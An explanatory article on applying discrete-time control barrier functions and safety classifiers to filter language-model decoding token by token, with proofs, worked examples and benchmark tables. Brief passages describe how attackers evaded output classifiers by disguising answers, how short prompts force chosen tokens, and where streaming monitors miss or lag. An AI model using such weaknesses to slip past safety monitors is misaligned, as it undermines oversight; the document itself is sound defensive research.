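# Discrete-time control barrier functions for token-by-token language model decoding

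## Barrier functions and text generation as a controlled process

A control barrier function is a tool from control engineering for keeping a system that changes over time, such as a car or robot, in safe states. It assigns each state a number, which is zero or positive if the state is safe and negative if it is unsafe. Engineers limit how fast this number may fall, and a controller that stays within the limit at every moment keeps the system safe. Since 2024, researchers have applied control barrier functions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time in a process called decoding. Here the state is the unfinished text, and a classifier that rates text for safety supplies the number. Each new token is a control action, like a steering movement, which a filter can correct before it takes effect.

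Barrier functions were first used for continuous-time systems. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, extended them to discrete-time systems, which advance in separate steps, and used the result to guide a two-legged robot among moving obstacles. Language models also work in separate steps, generating text one token at a time. Miyaoka and Inoue (2024), in *CBF-LLM*, applied a barrier filter to Llama 3, an openly available language model from Meta, to keep its output positive in tone.

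### The safety filter

Miyaoka and Inoue introduce the method with the example of assisted driving. Engineers call the driver's steering and pedal presses the nominal input, meaning the input the car would receive without assistance. A safety filter between the driver and the car passes this input on unchanged as long as it keeps the car clear of pedestrians. When the input would lead to a collision, the filter substitutes the closest input that avoids one, perhaps the same steering with a little more braking.

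To build such a filter, an engineer needs a barrier score h(x) for every state x of the car. The states with h(x) ≥ 0 make up the safe set. A simple candidate for h is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the desired clearance.

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard et al., 2025) describes a filter of this kind built for Assetto Corsa, a realistic racing simulator, and tested with 83 people. The study compared it with unassisted driving and with a "last-resort" filter, which leaves the driver alone until the car reaches the edge of the safe set and then takes over completely. The barrier filter made driving safer than it was without assistance, and did not reduce comfort or the drivers' sense of control. It was better than the last-resort filter on comfort, control and satisfaction, and at least as robust. A barrier filter starts making small corrections before the car reaches the edge,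 so the driver feels no sudden takeover.

### The barrier condition

In continuous time the condition is dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so that the score may fall quickly while it is high, only slowly when it is near zero, and not at all once it is zero. For a system that moves in steps, the barrier condition is

h(x(k+1)) ≥ γ·h(x(k)),

where k counts the steps. The decay parameter γ, a number from 0 to 1, is the fraction of the current score that has to survive each step.

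*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for getting from one condition to the other. In the simplest case, α(h) = a·h for some constant a. If an engineer reads the score every Δt seconds, the score keeps at least the fraction γ = e^(−aΔt) of its value from one reading to the next. For a car, the step version leaves out the motion between readings, but for text it leaves nothing out, because text has no states between steps.

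Suppose now that the system starts in the safe set and that the barrier condition holds at every step. Then for every k

h(x(k)) ≥ γ^k·h(x(0)).

The proof is by induction. At k = 0 the two sides are equal. If the inequality holds at some step k, the barrier condition gives h(x(k+1)) ≥ γ·h(x(k)), and because γ is not negative, γ·h(x(k)) ≥ γ·γ^k·h(x(0)) = γ^(k+1)·h(x(0)). So the inequality also holds at step k+1, and therefore at every step. When h(x(0)) ≥ 0, the right-hand side of the inequality is never negative, so the score stays nonnegative and the system stays in the safe set, a property control engineers call forward invariance.

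If the score starts at 0.8 and γ = 0.5, it must be at least 0.4 after one step, 0.2 after two, and 0.1 after three. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) describes these floors as a geometric sequence that bounds how fast the score can decay. The score reaches them only if it falls by the maximum allowed amount at every step. If the first step lowers the score only to 0.6, the next floor is 0.3 rather than 0.2, because the condition depends on the current score, not the initial one.

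With γ = 0 the condition reduces to h(x(k+1)) ≥ 0, so h may drop from 0.8 to 0.01 in a single step. With γ = 1, h may never fall, however high it is. Values in between set how abruptly the system may approach the edge of the safe set. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Dirckx et al., 2026) uses γ this way to limit how fast a mobile robot closes in on the walls around it.

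The original papers use different notation. Cosner and colleagues write α for what is γ here, while Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues write γ for what is 1 − γ here. Miyaoka and Inoue used α = 1 − γ in 2024, so α = 1 was their mildest setting. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) switches to γ. It also equates γ = 1 with a blocklist, a filter that removes only those tokens that would make the score negative, but under the paper's own inequality the blocklist corresponds to γ = 0.

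If the system starts outside the safe set, the induction still works, but the lower bound it gives on the score is negative. From −0.8 with γ = 0.5, the score must rise to at least −0.4, then −0.2, then −0.1. The system must move toward the safe set but may not reach it in any finite number of steps. The order of strictness also reverses outside the set, where γ = 0 requires a return to safety in one step and γ = 1 only requires that the score not fall. Some definitions impose the condition on all states and others only on safe ones. Oh et al. note that the narrower version still keeps a safe system safe but no longer drives an unsafe one back toward the safe set.

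Miyaoka and Inoue (2025) assume that decoding starts from a safe state, and their experiments use only openings whose first five tokens already had a positive score. A chatbot's operator cannot choose the openings. If a user begins with an abusive message and the classifier scores the prompt along with the reply, decoding starts at a negative score and the proof of forward invariance does not apply.

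### When a score is a control barrier function

The proof assumes that the barrier condition holds at every step. The definition of a control barrier function requires that a controller can make it hold. For a system x(k+1) = F(x(k), u(k)), where u is the control input that the filter may change, h is a control barrier function only if every safe state x has at least one available input u with h(F(x, u)) ≥ γ·h(x). The filter needs such an input because it chooses, from the inputs that satisfy this inequality, the one closest to the nominal input.

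In *Systematic Design of Discrete-time Control Barrier Functions using Maximal Output Admissible Sets*, Freire and Nicotra (2023) call a score a "candidate" if it has the right sign in the right places but may lack this property. They add that engineers commonly work with candidates because true barrier functions are hard to find.

The danger is clear in one of their test systems, where an object moves along a line and must keep its position between −1 and 1. Every tenth of a second the controller chooses an acceleration of at most 1.5 in either direction. In that time the position changes by 0.1 times the current velocity, and the velocity by 0.1 times the acceleration. Let the score be the distance to the nearer limit. An object at position 0.95 moving outward at velocity 1 has a score of 0.05, so it counts as safe. One step later it is at 1.05, outside the safe set, for every available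 acceleration and every choice of γ, because the acceleration changes the velocity first and the position only a step later.

The remedy is a score that takes speed into account. Wang and colleagues study a car on a race track whose state consists of position, heading, speed and turning rate. They compute the largest set of states from which the car can stay on the track indefinitely. At higher speeds, this set lies farther from the edges of the track because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. The score they use to compute the set is the smallest margin the car will have from now on if it makes the best possible choices. Oh and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate such a score using trial runs in the simulator, without equations for the car.

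The existence requirement also depends on γ. Freire and Nicotra prove that for γ = 0 it holds if and only if some controller can keep the system in the safe set forever. For larger γ, the requirement is sufficient for such a controller to exist but not necessary. For example, if an unfinished text has a score of 0.8 and the best available next token lowers it to 0.3, that token passes with γ = 0. With γ = 0.5 the floor is 0.4, so no token passes, although a safe continuation exists. The way a text classifier is constructed does not rule out such states, and experiments are needed to determine how often language models reach them.

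### Decoding as a state equation

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the common ground between the two fields, dates the rapid growth of this work to 2023. That year, *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) formalized a language model as a control system. The state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus all tokens generated so far, and time is counted in tokens. The possible states are all token sequences of any length.

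One step of decoding then goes as follows.

1. The model reads the prefix x(k) and computes the logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for a vocabulary of three tokens become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The outcome is the base distribution P(k).
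3. The decoding program selects a token t(k). It either takes the most probable one, which makes the whole process deterministic, or draws one at random according to P(k).
4. The program appends the token to the prefix: x(k+1) = x(k) ⊕ t(k), where ⊕ stands for concatenation. If the prefix is "It is a" and the token is "nice", the next state is "It is a nice".

Most implementations also divide the logits by a number called the temperature before step 2. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly.

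Bhargava and colleagues studied prompts as a means of control. In their system, each new token is either written by the controller or sampled from the model. They searched for short control prompts that would make a model produce a chosen next token after a passage from Wikipedia. With prompts of at most ten tokens, they could produce the actual next token in at least 97% of cases, and any of the 75 most likely tokens in at least 85%. They could also make some of the least likely tokens the most likely. The low probability a model assigns to a continuation is therefore weak protection against someone who controls part of the input.

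Barrier-based decoding puts the control at a different point. The model still proposes every token, and the filter acts between step 2 and step 3, on the probabilities. The nominal input is the model's own choice of token and the barrier condition becomes

h(x ⊕ t) ≥ γ·h(x).

A token t is allowed if it satisfies this condition for the current prefix x. If the prompt has a score of zero or more and the program draws only allowed tokens, the same induction as above shows that the score stays at zero or above until the text ends. Other designs change the logits, or the activations (the vectors inside the model from which it computes the logits), and do not restrict the choice of token directly.

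### How text differs from a robot

Text is in several respects easier to control than a robot. A decoding program has the complete prefix in memory, whereas a robot has to estimate its state from sensors, with some error. A robot is also subject to disturbances after the controller has acted, such as a slippery floor or a gust of wind. Cosner and colleagues study random disturbances with no upper limit, such as normally distributed ones. They can prove only a bound on the probability that the system leaves the safe set within a given number of steps, because a large enough disturbance will eventually push the system out of any bounded set.

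Sampling a token is also random, but here the randomness enters before the state changes. The filter can check the possible tokens in advance and exclude the bad ones, and the token drawn then determines the next prefix. The filter can therefore guarantee that h never becomes negative, even though the text is random.

Text generation also has a finite number of control inputs. A steering angle can take infinitely many values, and a filter for a car has to search among them. In continuous time this search is often a quadratic program, which computers solve very quickly. Agrawal and Sreenath found that in discrete time it becomes a general nonlinear program, which is harder to solve. With a finite vocabulary, a decoder can check tokens one at a time instead of solving an optimization problem. It appends each candidate token, computes the score and compares it with γ·h(x). The computing time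 depends mainly on how many times the classifier has to run.

Checking candidates one at a time is also close to the only option, because the score has no useful gradient over tokens. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change of input would raise the score. But token numbers are arbitrary labels, so token 501 need not resemble token 500, and a token cannot be changed slightly. Methods that use gradients therefore need a continuous quantity elsewhere in the model. Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *BarrierSteer*, apply the barrier condition to activations. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, treat the passage through the model's layers as continuous motion and require a score that can be differentiated twice. They state that their guarantees apply to this idealised model and its score, and that the idealisation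 leaves out the token sampling on which deployed language models rely.

A car can brake, reverse, and usually stay safe once parked, but this kind of decoding can only add words to the prefix. An unfortunate phrase therefore stays in the state and affects every later score. The score must also make sense for prefixes of any length, most of which end mid-sentence.

The largest difference is that nobody can write down the true safe set for text. For a race track, Wang and colleagues define the safe set by requiring the position to stay between the track boundaries, the speed between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second, and the turning rate within its limits. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues compute the distance from each corner of the robot to each edge of the free space. No such formula separates harmful from harmless text. Tran and colleagues therefore learn the boundary from labelled examples, and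 their guarantees are conditional on the learned score capturing the intended notion of safety. Miyaoka and Inoue apply an existing sentiment classifier, trained on complete texts, to unfinished ones. In both cases, the induction concerns the classifier's score. If the classifier gives a harmful text a score of 0.3, that text lies inside the safe set defined by the classifier, and even a filter that works perfectly will let it through.

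## Turning a safety classifier into a score for unfinished text

Researchers have obtained a barrier score for unfinished text in three ways. The quickest is to run an existing classifier, made for complete texts, on unfinished text. Another is to train a new classifier on prefixes, giving each prefix the safety label of the whole response it came from. A more principled way is to use the value function V(x), the probability that the complete text will be safe if the unmodified model continues from the prefix x. The barrier score is h(x) = V(x) − c for some threshold c, so a prefix counts as safe if V(x) is at least c.

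### A classifier made for complete texts

Miyaoka and Inoue took a ready-made sentiment classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model that reads and classifies text instead of writing it. For any text, the classifier outputs three numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, for negative, neutral and positive sentiment. The barrier score is the positive number minus the larger of the other two:

h(x) = s_pos(x) − max(s_neg(x), s_neu(x)).

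If the outputs are 0.1 for negative, 0.2 for neutral and 0.7 for positive, the score is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. It can range from −1 to 1.

A text can belong to this safe set without being clearly positive. If the classifier gives 0.40 to the positive label and 0.25 and 0.35 to the other two, the score is still 0.05. Neutral texts fall outside the set, so a correct train timetable would count as unsafe. This suits an experiment that aimed to produce positive text. A developer who only wanted to keep out hostile text could use max(s_pos, s_neu) − s_neg instead, with no new training.

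Miyaoka and Inoue warn that a classifier trained on whole texts may rate "It is a nice day." accurately but misjudge the fragment "It is a". The fragment has no sentiment yet, since the next word could be "nice" or "disgrace", but the classifier still outputs three numbers for it.

A fragment can also have a clear sentiment that the full sentence lacks. The paper's example is "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!" The full sentence is friendly enough, but the decoder reaches the insult "You are clumsy" first. A filter that requires a nonnegative score at every step removes "clumsy", so the model never writes the friendly half. Reversing the sentence causes the opposite error, because "You have high aspirations, but you are" reads as praise until the model adds "clumsy".

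Miyaoka and Inoue propose postponing the check. The decoder draws several continuations of H tokens each, scores them only at their ends, and chooses among those that satisfy the barrier condition. Their experiments used H = 3, which is too short for their own example, because three tokens after "You are" the text has reached "clumsy, but" at best. Postponing the check also weakens the forward invariance result. It then covers only the ends of the blocks, so the score may be negative within a block.

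### Bad so far, or likely to end badly

A low score for a prefix can mean that the text already contains something harmful or that it is likely to end badly. "You are clumsy" is already harmful, but the text need not end badly. "Certainly! Here is the complete recipe for the nerve agent. First," contains no harmful information yet, but will probably end badly.

How much the difference matters depends on whether later words can undo the harm. They can soften an insult, or turn a false statement into a quotation that the text goes on to refute. But information such as a home address, a password or working instructions for a weapon is just as useful to the reader even if the next paragraph condemns it.

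Sometimes the rules for judging safety determine the label before the text is finished. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, used a language model as the judge and instructed it to label any answer containing an explicit slur unsafe, even if the answer quotes the slur as an example of what not to say. Under that rule, an unfinished answer that already contains an explicit slur is unsafe however it continues.

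Once the prefix contains irreversible harm, every continuation contains it too, so V(x) = 0 and the two readings agree. Before that point they can differ widely, and the forecast is more useful for a filter. A score that registers only harm already in the text has the same defect as the distance in the previous section, which was positive even though the moving object was certain to cross its limit, while V accounts for where the text is heading.

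V still differs from the score that Wang and colleagues computed for the race track. Their score is based on the best possible choices from now on, whereas V is based on how the model usually continues. A low V therefore means only that the model seldom produces a safe continuation unaided, and one may still exist.

Alibaba's Qwen team combined both readings when it made training labels for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a classifier that judges a response token by token. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, describe how they located the first harmful token in a response already labelled unsafe or "controversial", their term for borderline cases:

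1. Several language models continued each prefix, and a classifier for complete texts judged the results. A prefix failed if at least 85% of its completions were unsafe or controversial.
2. A large language model judged the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what would follow.

The boundary was the first token at which the prefix failed both tests. That token and all later ones received the whole response's label, and all earlier tokens counted as safe.

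The second test keeps harmless words from being labeled unsafe just because their continuations are harmful. After a harmful question, some models produce a harmful answer from almost any opening, so even "The" would fail the first test. Ignoring such openings is sensible for an alarm that cuts off a response, but in a barrier score it removes the early warning, because a clean prefix with V = 0.1 gets the label "safe".

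### Labels inherited from the whole response

Token labels are hard to get from people. Zhao and colleagues cite low agreement among annotators about single tokens, and for their test set they asked annotators to mark the first unsafe sentence instead. A label for a whole response is much easier to get.

Tran and colleagues, who apply the barrier condition to activations, copy the response's label to every token position, so a 200-token response yields 200 training examples. If the harmful passage begins at token 150, the 149 prefixes before it are also labeled unsafe, even though they contain nothing harmful.

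Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, explain what such labels do in training. Suppose that two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one of them turns harmful later. The classifier meets the same opening once with the label "harmful" and once with "harmless", and ordinary training pushes its estimated probability of harm to 0.5. More generally, let q be the share of training responses with a given opening that are harmful, and p the classifier's output for that opening. The average cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of error for predicted probabilities, is

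−q·ln p − (1 − q)·ln(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = q.

This is a fault only if the score is meant to judge the opening itself, because inherited labels are noisy for that purpose and 0.5 is the wrong score. For predicting how the text will end, the labels are correct and 0.5 is the right score. If the training responses are random samples from the model that the filter will control, q is that model's probability of an unsafe ending and V(x) is 1 − q.

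The source of the responses matters. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers generated harmful and harmless outputs with a model that had not been trained to be harmless. A classifier trained on such data estimates how often an opening leads to harm in that data, not in the protected model's conversations.

The loss function also affects what the score means. Tran and colleagues use a hinge loss, which is zero for a safe example if its score is at least 0, and zero for an unsafe one if its score is at or below a small negative margin −ε. For a single barrier with equal weights on both classes, an opening that occurs with both labels has the lowest loss at a score of 0 if most of its responses are safe and at −ε if most are unsafe. Openings with a 5% and a 45% risk of a harmful ending would both get a score of 0. Such training can separate safe from unsafe activations,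 but it gives no reason to treat the size of the score as a degree of safety, even though the barrier condition compares scores by size.

Anthropic's researchers have moved toward the "bad so far" reading. The 2025 classifier predicted at every token whether the complete output would be harmful. During training, they gradually replaced each prediction with the highest one up to that point, because a system cannot undo its decision to stop a response. A barrier score built from this running maximum could fall but never rise, so adding "but you have high aspirations" would not improve it.

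For its successor, a small classifier on the activations, Cunningham and colleagues average the outputs over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position by e^z, where z is the averaged output. A position where z = 3, a confident prediction of harm, gets about 1,100 times the weight of one where z = −4. The loss therefore barely penalizes the classifier for rating the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but heavily penalizes a confident alarm in a harmless exchange. In tests on about 7,000 attempts to extract dangerous information, the averaging and the weighting each lowered the attackers' success rate, and using both lowered it the most.

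A classifier that is accurate on complete texts can still perform poorly on prefixes, as *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) shows most clearly. Its classifier, ToRA, reuses most of the generating model's computation. When trained with labels only at the last token of each prompt and response, ToRA detected 19.9% of unsafe responses while they were being written, at a threshold that flagged at most 5% of safe ones. Adding labels at 128 further positions per response raised detection to 83.5%, while accuracy on complete responses stayed nearly the same.

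### Estimating the value function

Einbinder and colleagues define V as the expected value of a reward that is 1 if the complete response is safe and 0 if it is not. It follows that the value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base distribution:

V(x) = Σ P(t)·V(x ⊕ t), summed over all tokens t.

If the model continues with a token of value 0.95 in 80% of cases and a token of value 0.40 in the other 20%, the current value is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84. This solves the problem of scoring "It is a", because V is defined by the fragment's possible endings. "You are clumsy" would score well if the model nearly always added something kind.

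The drawback is that V is specific to one model and one set of sampling settings. A different model, or the same model at a higher temperature, continues the same text with different probabilities and therefore has a different V.

One can estimate V(x) by having the model finish the text many times and calculating the fraction of completions that are safe. With 100 completions and a true value of 0.9, the standard error is 0.03. But a filter needs this estimate for every candidate token, so with 40 candidates it would need 4,000 completions to choose a single token.

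Value-filtered decoding, the method that Einbinder and colleagues published in May 2026, uses a small network instead. They trained it as follows.

1. They took 5,000 prompts from each of three public datasets, HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, and sampled 16 or 24 responses to each prompt.
2. The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged each response safe or unsafe. On a balanced sample of 280 responses the researchers agreed with it in 91.4% of cases, after they had revised its instructions several times to improve agreement.
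3. A network with three layers learned to predict the verdict from the generating model's activations at each token. All tokens of a response shared its label.

The training loss also penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring tokens. For a base model with activations of length 4,096, such as Mistral 7B, the network has about 34 million parameters, roughly half a percent of the base model's size.

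The paper's appendix reports how well this network, usually called a probe, predicts the verdict on the complete response. The researchers divided each response into quarters, averaged the probe's outputs within each quarter, and counted an average below 0.5 as a prediction of "unsafe". The table shows the range of results across the four quarters. The share of safe responses comes from a separate set of 1,000 examples per dataset.

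| Dataset | Safe responses | Accuracy | Unsafe responses found | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | about 86% | 93.0–93.4% | 68.5–77.5% | 0.13–0.16 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | about 79% | 91.5–93.2% | 75.9–78.5% | 0.17–0.18 |
| BeaverTails | about 86% | 93.4–94.9% | 53.0–71.3% | 0.16–0.20 |

An accuracy of 93% is less impressive than it sounds, since always predicting "safe" would be about 86% accurate on two of the datasets. The share of unsafe responses detected is more informative, and the probe missed almost half of them in BeaverTails when scoring the first quarter of each response. A filter also has to act on single tokens, so it can't smooth out errors by averaging over a quarter of the response. However, the probe is about as accurate in the first quarter as in the last, probably because the prompt and the first few words already reveal whether the model will comply or refuse.

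Calibration error is the average gap between the probability the probe outputs and the share of prefixes that actually end safely. If the probe outputs 0.8 for a group of prefixes, about 80% of them should end safely. Errors of 0.13 to 0.20 are large for a score defined as a probability.

The training method may account for part of the gap. Unsafe responses were rare, so the researchers gave them a weight of 0.7 and safe ones 0.3. In ordinary cross-entropy training, these weights alone would turn a true 0.86 probability of a safe ending into an output of about 0.72. The loss function also emphasized hard examples, which distorts the outputs further. A threshold of c = 0.5 on the probe therefore doesn't mean a 50% chance of a safe ending.

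### The barrier condition depends on the scale

Value-filtered decoding requires only V ≥ c at each token, which is the barrier condition with γ = 0. An increasing transformation of the score that keeps zero fixed doesn't change which tokens this condition allows, but it can when γ is between 0 and 1.

If c = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, a token that lowers V from 0.99 to 0.90 lowers the probability-scale score, h = V − 0.5, from 0.49 to 0.40. The floor is half of 0.49, or 0.245, so the token passes easily.

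Many classifiers work internally with log-odds, ln(V/(1 − V)), which is also zero at V = 0.5. On this scale the score falls from ln 99 = 4.595 to ln 9 = 2.197, which is below the floor of 2.298, so the same token fails. Both scores define the same safe set and rank all prefixes in the same order.

| Current V | Lowest next V allowed, probability scale | Lowest next V allowed, log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
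| 0.600 | 0.550 | 0.551 |
| 0.800 | 0.650 | 0.667 |
| 0.990 | 0.745 | 0.909 |
| 0.999 | 0.750 | 0.969 |

The probability and log-odds scales hardly differ near the edge of the safe set. They diverge when the probability of a safe ending is close to 1, because log-odds there reflect relative changes in risk. A fall in that probability from 0.99 to 0.90 raises the risk of an unsafe ending tenfold, from 1% to 10%, while an equal fall from 0.60 to 0.51 raises it only from 40% to 49%.

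Multiplying the score by a positive constant doesn't affect the barrier condition, since both sides are multiplied by the same amount. Nonlinear transformations do affect it, except at γ = 0, where only the sign of the next score matters, and at γ = 1, where only the direction of the change matters. How strict a value such as γ = 0.5 is therefore depends on how the score is defined. Miyaoka and Inoue got their most natural text at γ = 0.4, but their score is a difference between sentiment outputs, so there is no reason to expect 0.4 to be equally strict for V or for a barrier over activations.

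The log-odds scale looks useful for text, where a rise in risk from 1% to 10% seems worth noticing, but it requires a very well-calibrated classifier. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.999 are almost equal, yet their log-odds are 4.6 and 6.9. With the calibration errors that Einbinder and colleagues measured, the probe cannot reliably tell a true value of 0.99 from one of 0.90, so a strict rule at the top of the scale would react mostly to noise.

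### How well current classifiers judge prefixes

Streaming classifiers judge a response while the model is still writing it. Their developers use them mainly to decide when to stop the output, but tests of these classifiers give the best available measure of how well a classifier can score unfinished text.

The 2025 paper *From Judgment to Interference* presents a streaming monitor that estimates at each token whether the full response, including the part not yet written, will be harmful. It was trained on 29,000 prompt-response pairs with token-level labels. An operator can set it to stop the output at the first token it flags as harmful or after k such tokens. Waiting for more tokens reduces false alarms but delays the stop. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that the monitor reaches a macro-F1 of at least 0.95 after seeing about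 18% of the response on average. F1 combines the share of harmful texts found with the share of alarms that are correct, and macro-F1 averages this score over the harmful and harmless classes.

Qwen3Guard-Stream raises an alarm when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 813 unsafe or controversial responses in which annotators had marked the first offending sentence. In nearly 86% of them, the first flagged token fell within that sentence. Detection was harder in responses that included the reasoning some models write before they answer. The classifier detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of 569 such responses. Judging token by token lowered its F1 by about two points compared with the version that reads the complete text.

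These figures were not measured at a fixed false-alarm rate. In November 2026, Zibakhsh and colleagues compared the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream with ToRA and with SingProbe, a lightweight probe on activations, at fixed rates. They set each classifier's threshold to flag at most 5%, and then at most 1%, of 1,703 safe responses, and ran it on the same 813 responses from the Qwen team. The delay is the median number of tokens between the start of the unsafe passage and the alarm.

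| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingProbe | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses caught, 5% false alarms | 84.7% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
| Median delay in tokens | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Unsafe responses caught, 1% false alarms | 61.0% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| Median delay in tokens | 17 | 12 | 8.3 |
| Extra time per generated token | 86% | 1.6% | 3.5% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, even the best of the three misses almost 40% of unsafe responses. The thresholds also don't transfer perfectly to other data. On safe responses from BeaverTails, the 5% setting gave false alarm rates of 8.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 8.3% for ToRA.

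The ranking depends in part on the source of the labels for where harm begins. ToRA learned these starting points from Qwen3Guard-Stream, which helps explain why the two perform similarly. SingProbe came out ahead on a different benchmark, where the language model that annotated SingProbe's training data also labeled the starting points.

Anthropic's classifiers have had a harder test, against people paid to defeat them. The first system judged prompts and outputs separately, and attackers got around it by having the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemicals "food flavorings". Cunningham and colleagues therefore score the output together with the prompt that explains the disguise. This cut the rate of serious vulnerabilities from 0.019 to 0.009 per thousand attempts, although the new classifier was also larger. The improvement is a good reason to compute h on the whole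 prefix, including the prompt, rather than on the reply alone. The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, and about 1,700 hours of attacks turned up one serious vulnerability. These results are for a complete defence on a narrow range of topics, chiefly chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and don't include the accuracy on individual prefixes or the delay.

The delay is a serious problem for a barrier filter. The median delay is seven tokens, so in half of the responses the classifier catches, it allows seven or more tokens of the unsafe passage before it reacts. An alarm system can keep those tokens from the user by briefly holding back the output, but in barrier-based decoding they stay in the prefix.

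A filter also needs many more scores from the classifier than an alarm, which scores only one new prefix per step. A filter that considers 40 candidate tokens per step, the number Einbinder and colleagues used, scores up to 40 prefixes each time, or up to 12,000 over a 300-token response. The model never continues most of these prefixes. Zibakhsh and colleagues replayed existing responses, so their figures cover only prefixes of text that was actually written, and the classifier's accuracy on rejected candidates could be better or worse.

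## The token filter and what its decay parameter does

Once a classifier can score any prefix, the filter takes only a few lines of code. Miyaoka and Inoue call the combination of model and filter CBF-LLM. The filter doesn't change the model's weights, so an operator can add it to an existing model, swap the classifier or switch the filter off without retraining. The filter needs the probabilities of the possible next tokens, so it can't work with services that return only finished text.

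### One decoding step

The operator fixes the decay parameter γ and a number K. At each prefix x the program then does the following.

1. It sorts all tokens by their base probability P(t), most likely first.
2. It takes the next token on the list, appends it to the prefix and runs the classifier to get h(x ⊕ t).
3. It keeps the token if h(x ⊕ t) ≥ γ·h(x) and discards it otherwise.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has kept K tokens.
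5. It divides the probability of each kept token by the sum of the kept probabilities, so that they add up to 1. Every other token gets probability zero.
6. It draws the next token at random from the result.

The limit K saves time because without it the classifier would have to run on every token in the vocabulary at every step, and Llama 3's vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens. Miyaoka and Inoue used K = 30 throughout.

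Ordinary top-K sampling keeps the K most likely tokens. The filter also keeps K tokens, but it skips any that fail the condition and continues down the list to replace them. If 12 of the 42 most likely tokens fail, the filter with K = 30 draws from the other 30, including some that ordinary top-30 sampling could never produce. As printed, the loop has no exit for a prefix with fewer than K allowed tokens, so a working program also has to stop at the end of the list.

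### An example with five tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, the current score is 0.5, and K is large enough to have no effect. The barrier condition requires a next score of at least 0 for γ = 0, at least 0.25 for γ = 0.5, and at least 0.5 for γ = 1. The last three columns give the probabilities after filtering.

| Token | Base probability | Next score | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
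| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.444 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.278 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.222 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.056 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Allowed mass | | | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| KL cost | | | 0.105 | 0.693 | 3.0 |

The allowed mass is the sum of the base probabilities of the allowed tokens. With γ = 0, the filter is a plain blocklist and removes only token 4, which would make the score negative. With γ = 0.5, it also removes token 1, the most probable token, because the score would fall from 0.5 to 0.10, more than the filter allows. With γ = 1, only token 5 is left, so the decoder must choose it even though its base probability is only 0.05.

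Tokens that pass the filter keep their relative probabilities. For example, token 2 is 1.25 times as likely as token 3 in the base distribution and in the two columns where both tokens remain.

Equation 11 in Miyaoka and Inoue's 2024 paper has the inequality the wrong way round, as h(x ⊕ t) − h(x) ≤ −α·h(x). With α = 0.5, this version would keep tokens 1 and 4, the two that the filter should remove. The general condition earlier in the paper and the pseudocode both have ≥, so programmers should follow the pseudocode instead of equation 11.

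### Why rescaling is the smallest possible change

A filter for a car picks the safe input closest to the driver's own. For a filter on probabilities, "closest" needs a measure of distance between distributions, and Miyaoka and Inoue use the KL divergence of the filtered distribution Q from the base distribution P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(t)·ln(Q(t)/P(t)), summed over all tokens t.

The KL divergence of Q from P is zero if Q equals P, and positive otherwise. They prove that steps 3 and 5, applied to the whole vocabulary, give the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from P among those that satisfy the barrier condition with certainty.

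A short proof also gives the size of the change. Let M be the allowed mass, and assume that it is not zero. Let Q* be the filter's output, so that Q*(t) = P(t)/M for allowed tokens and 0 for the rest. Any competing distribution Q must also give disallowed tokens probability zero. For allowed tokens P(t) = M·Q*(t), and therefore

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(t)·ln(Q(t)/(M·Q*(t))) = KL(Q‖Q*) − ln M.

−ln M is the same for every Q, and KL(Q‖Q*) is never negative and is zero only if Q = Q*. So Q* is the unique minimizer, and the minimum value is −ln M. In the example, this value is 0.105 for M = 0.90, 0.693 for M = 0.50 and 3.0 for M = 0.05.

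The argument changes little when the limit K applies. M is then the total probability of the K kept tokens. The loop keeps the most likely allowed tokens, so no other choice of K allowed tokens gives a larger M.

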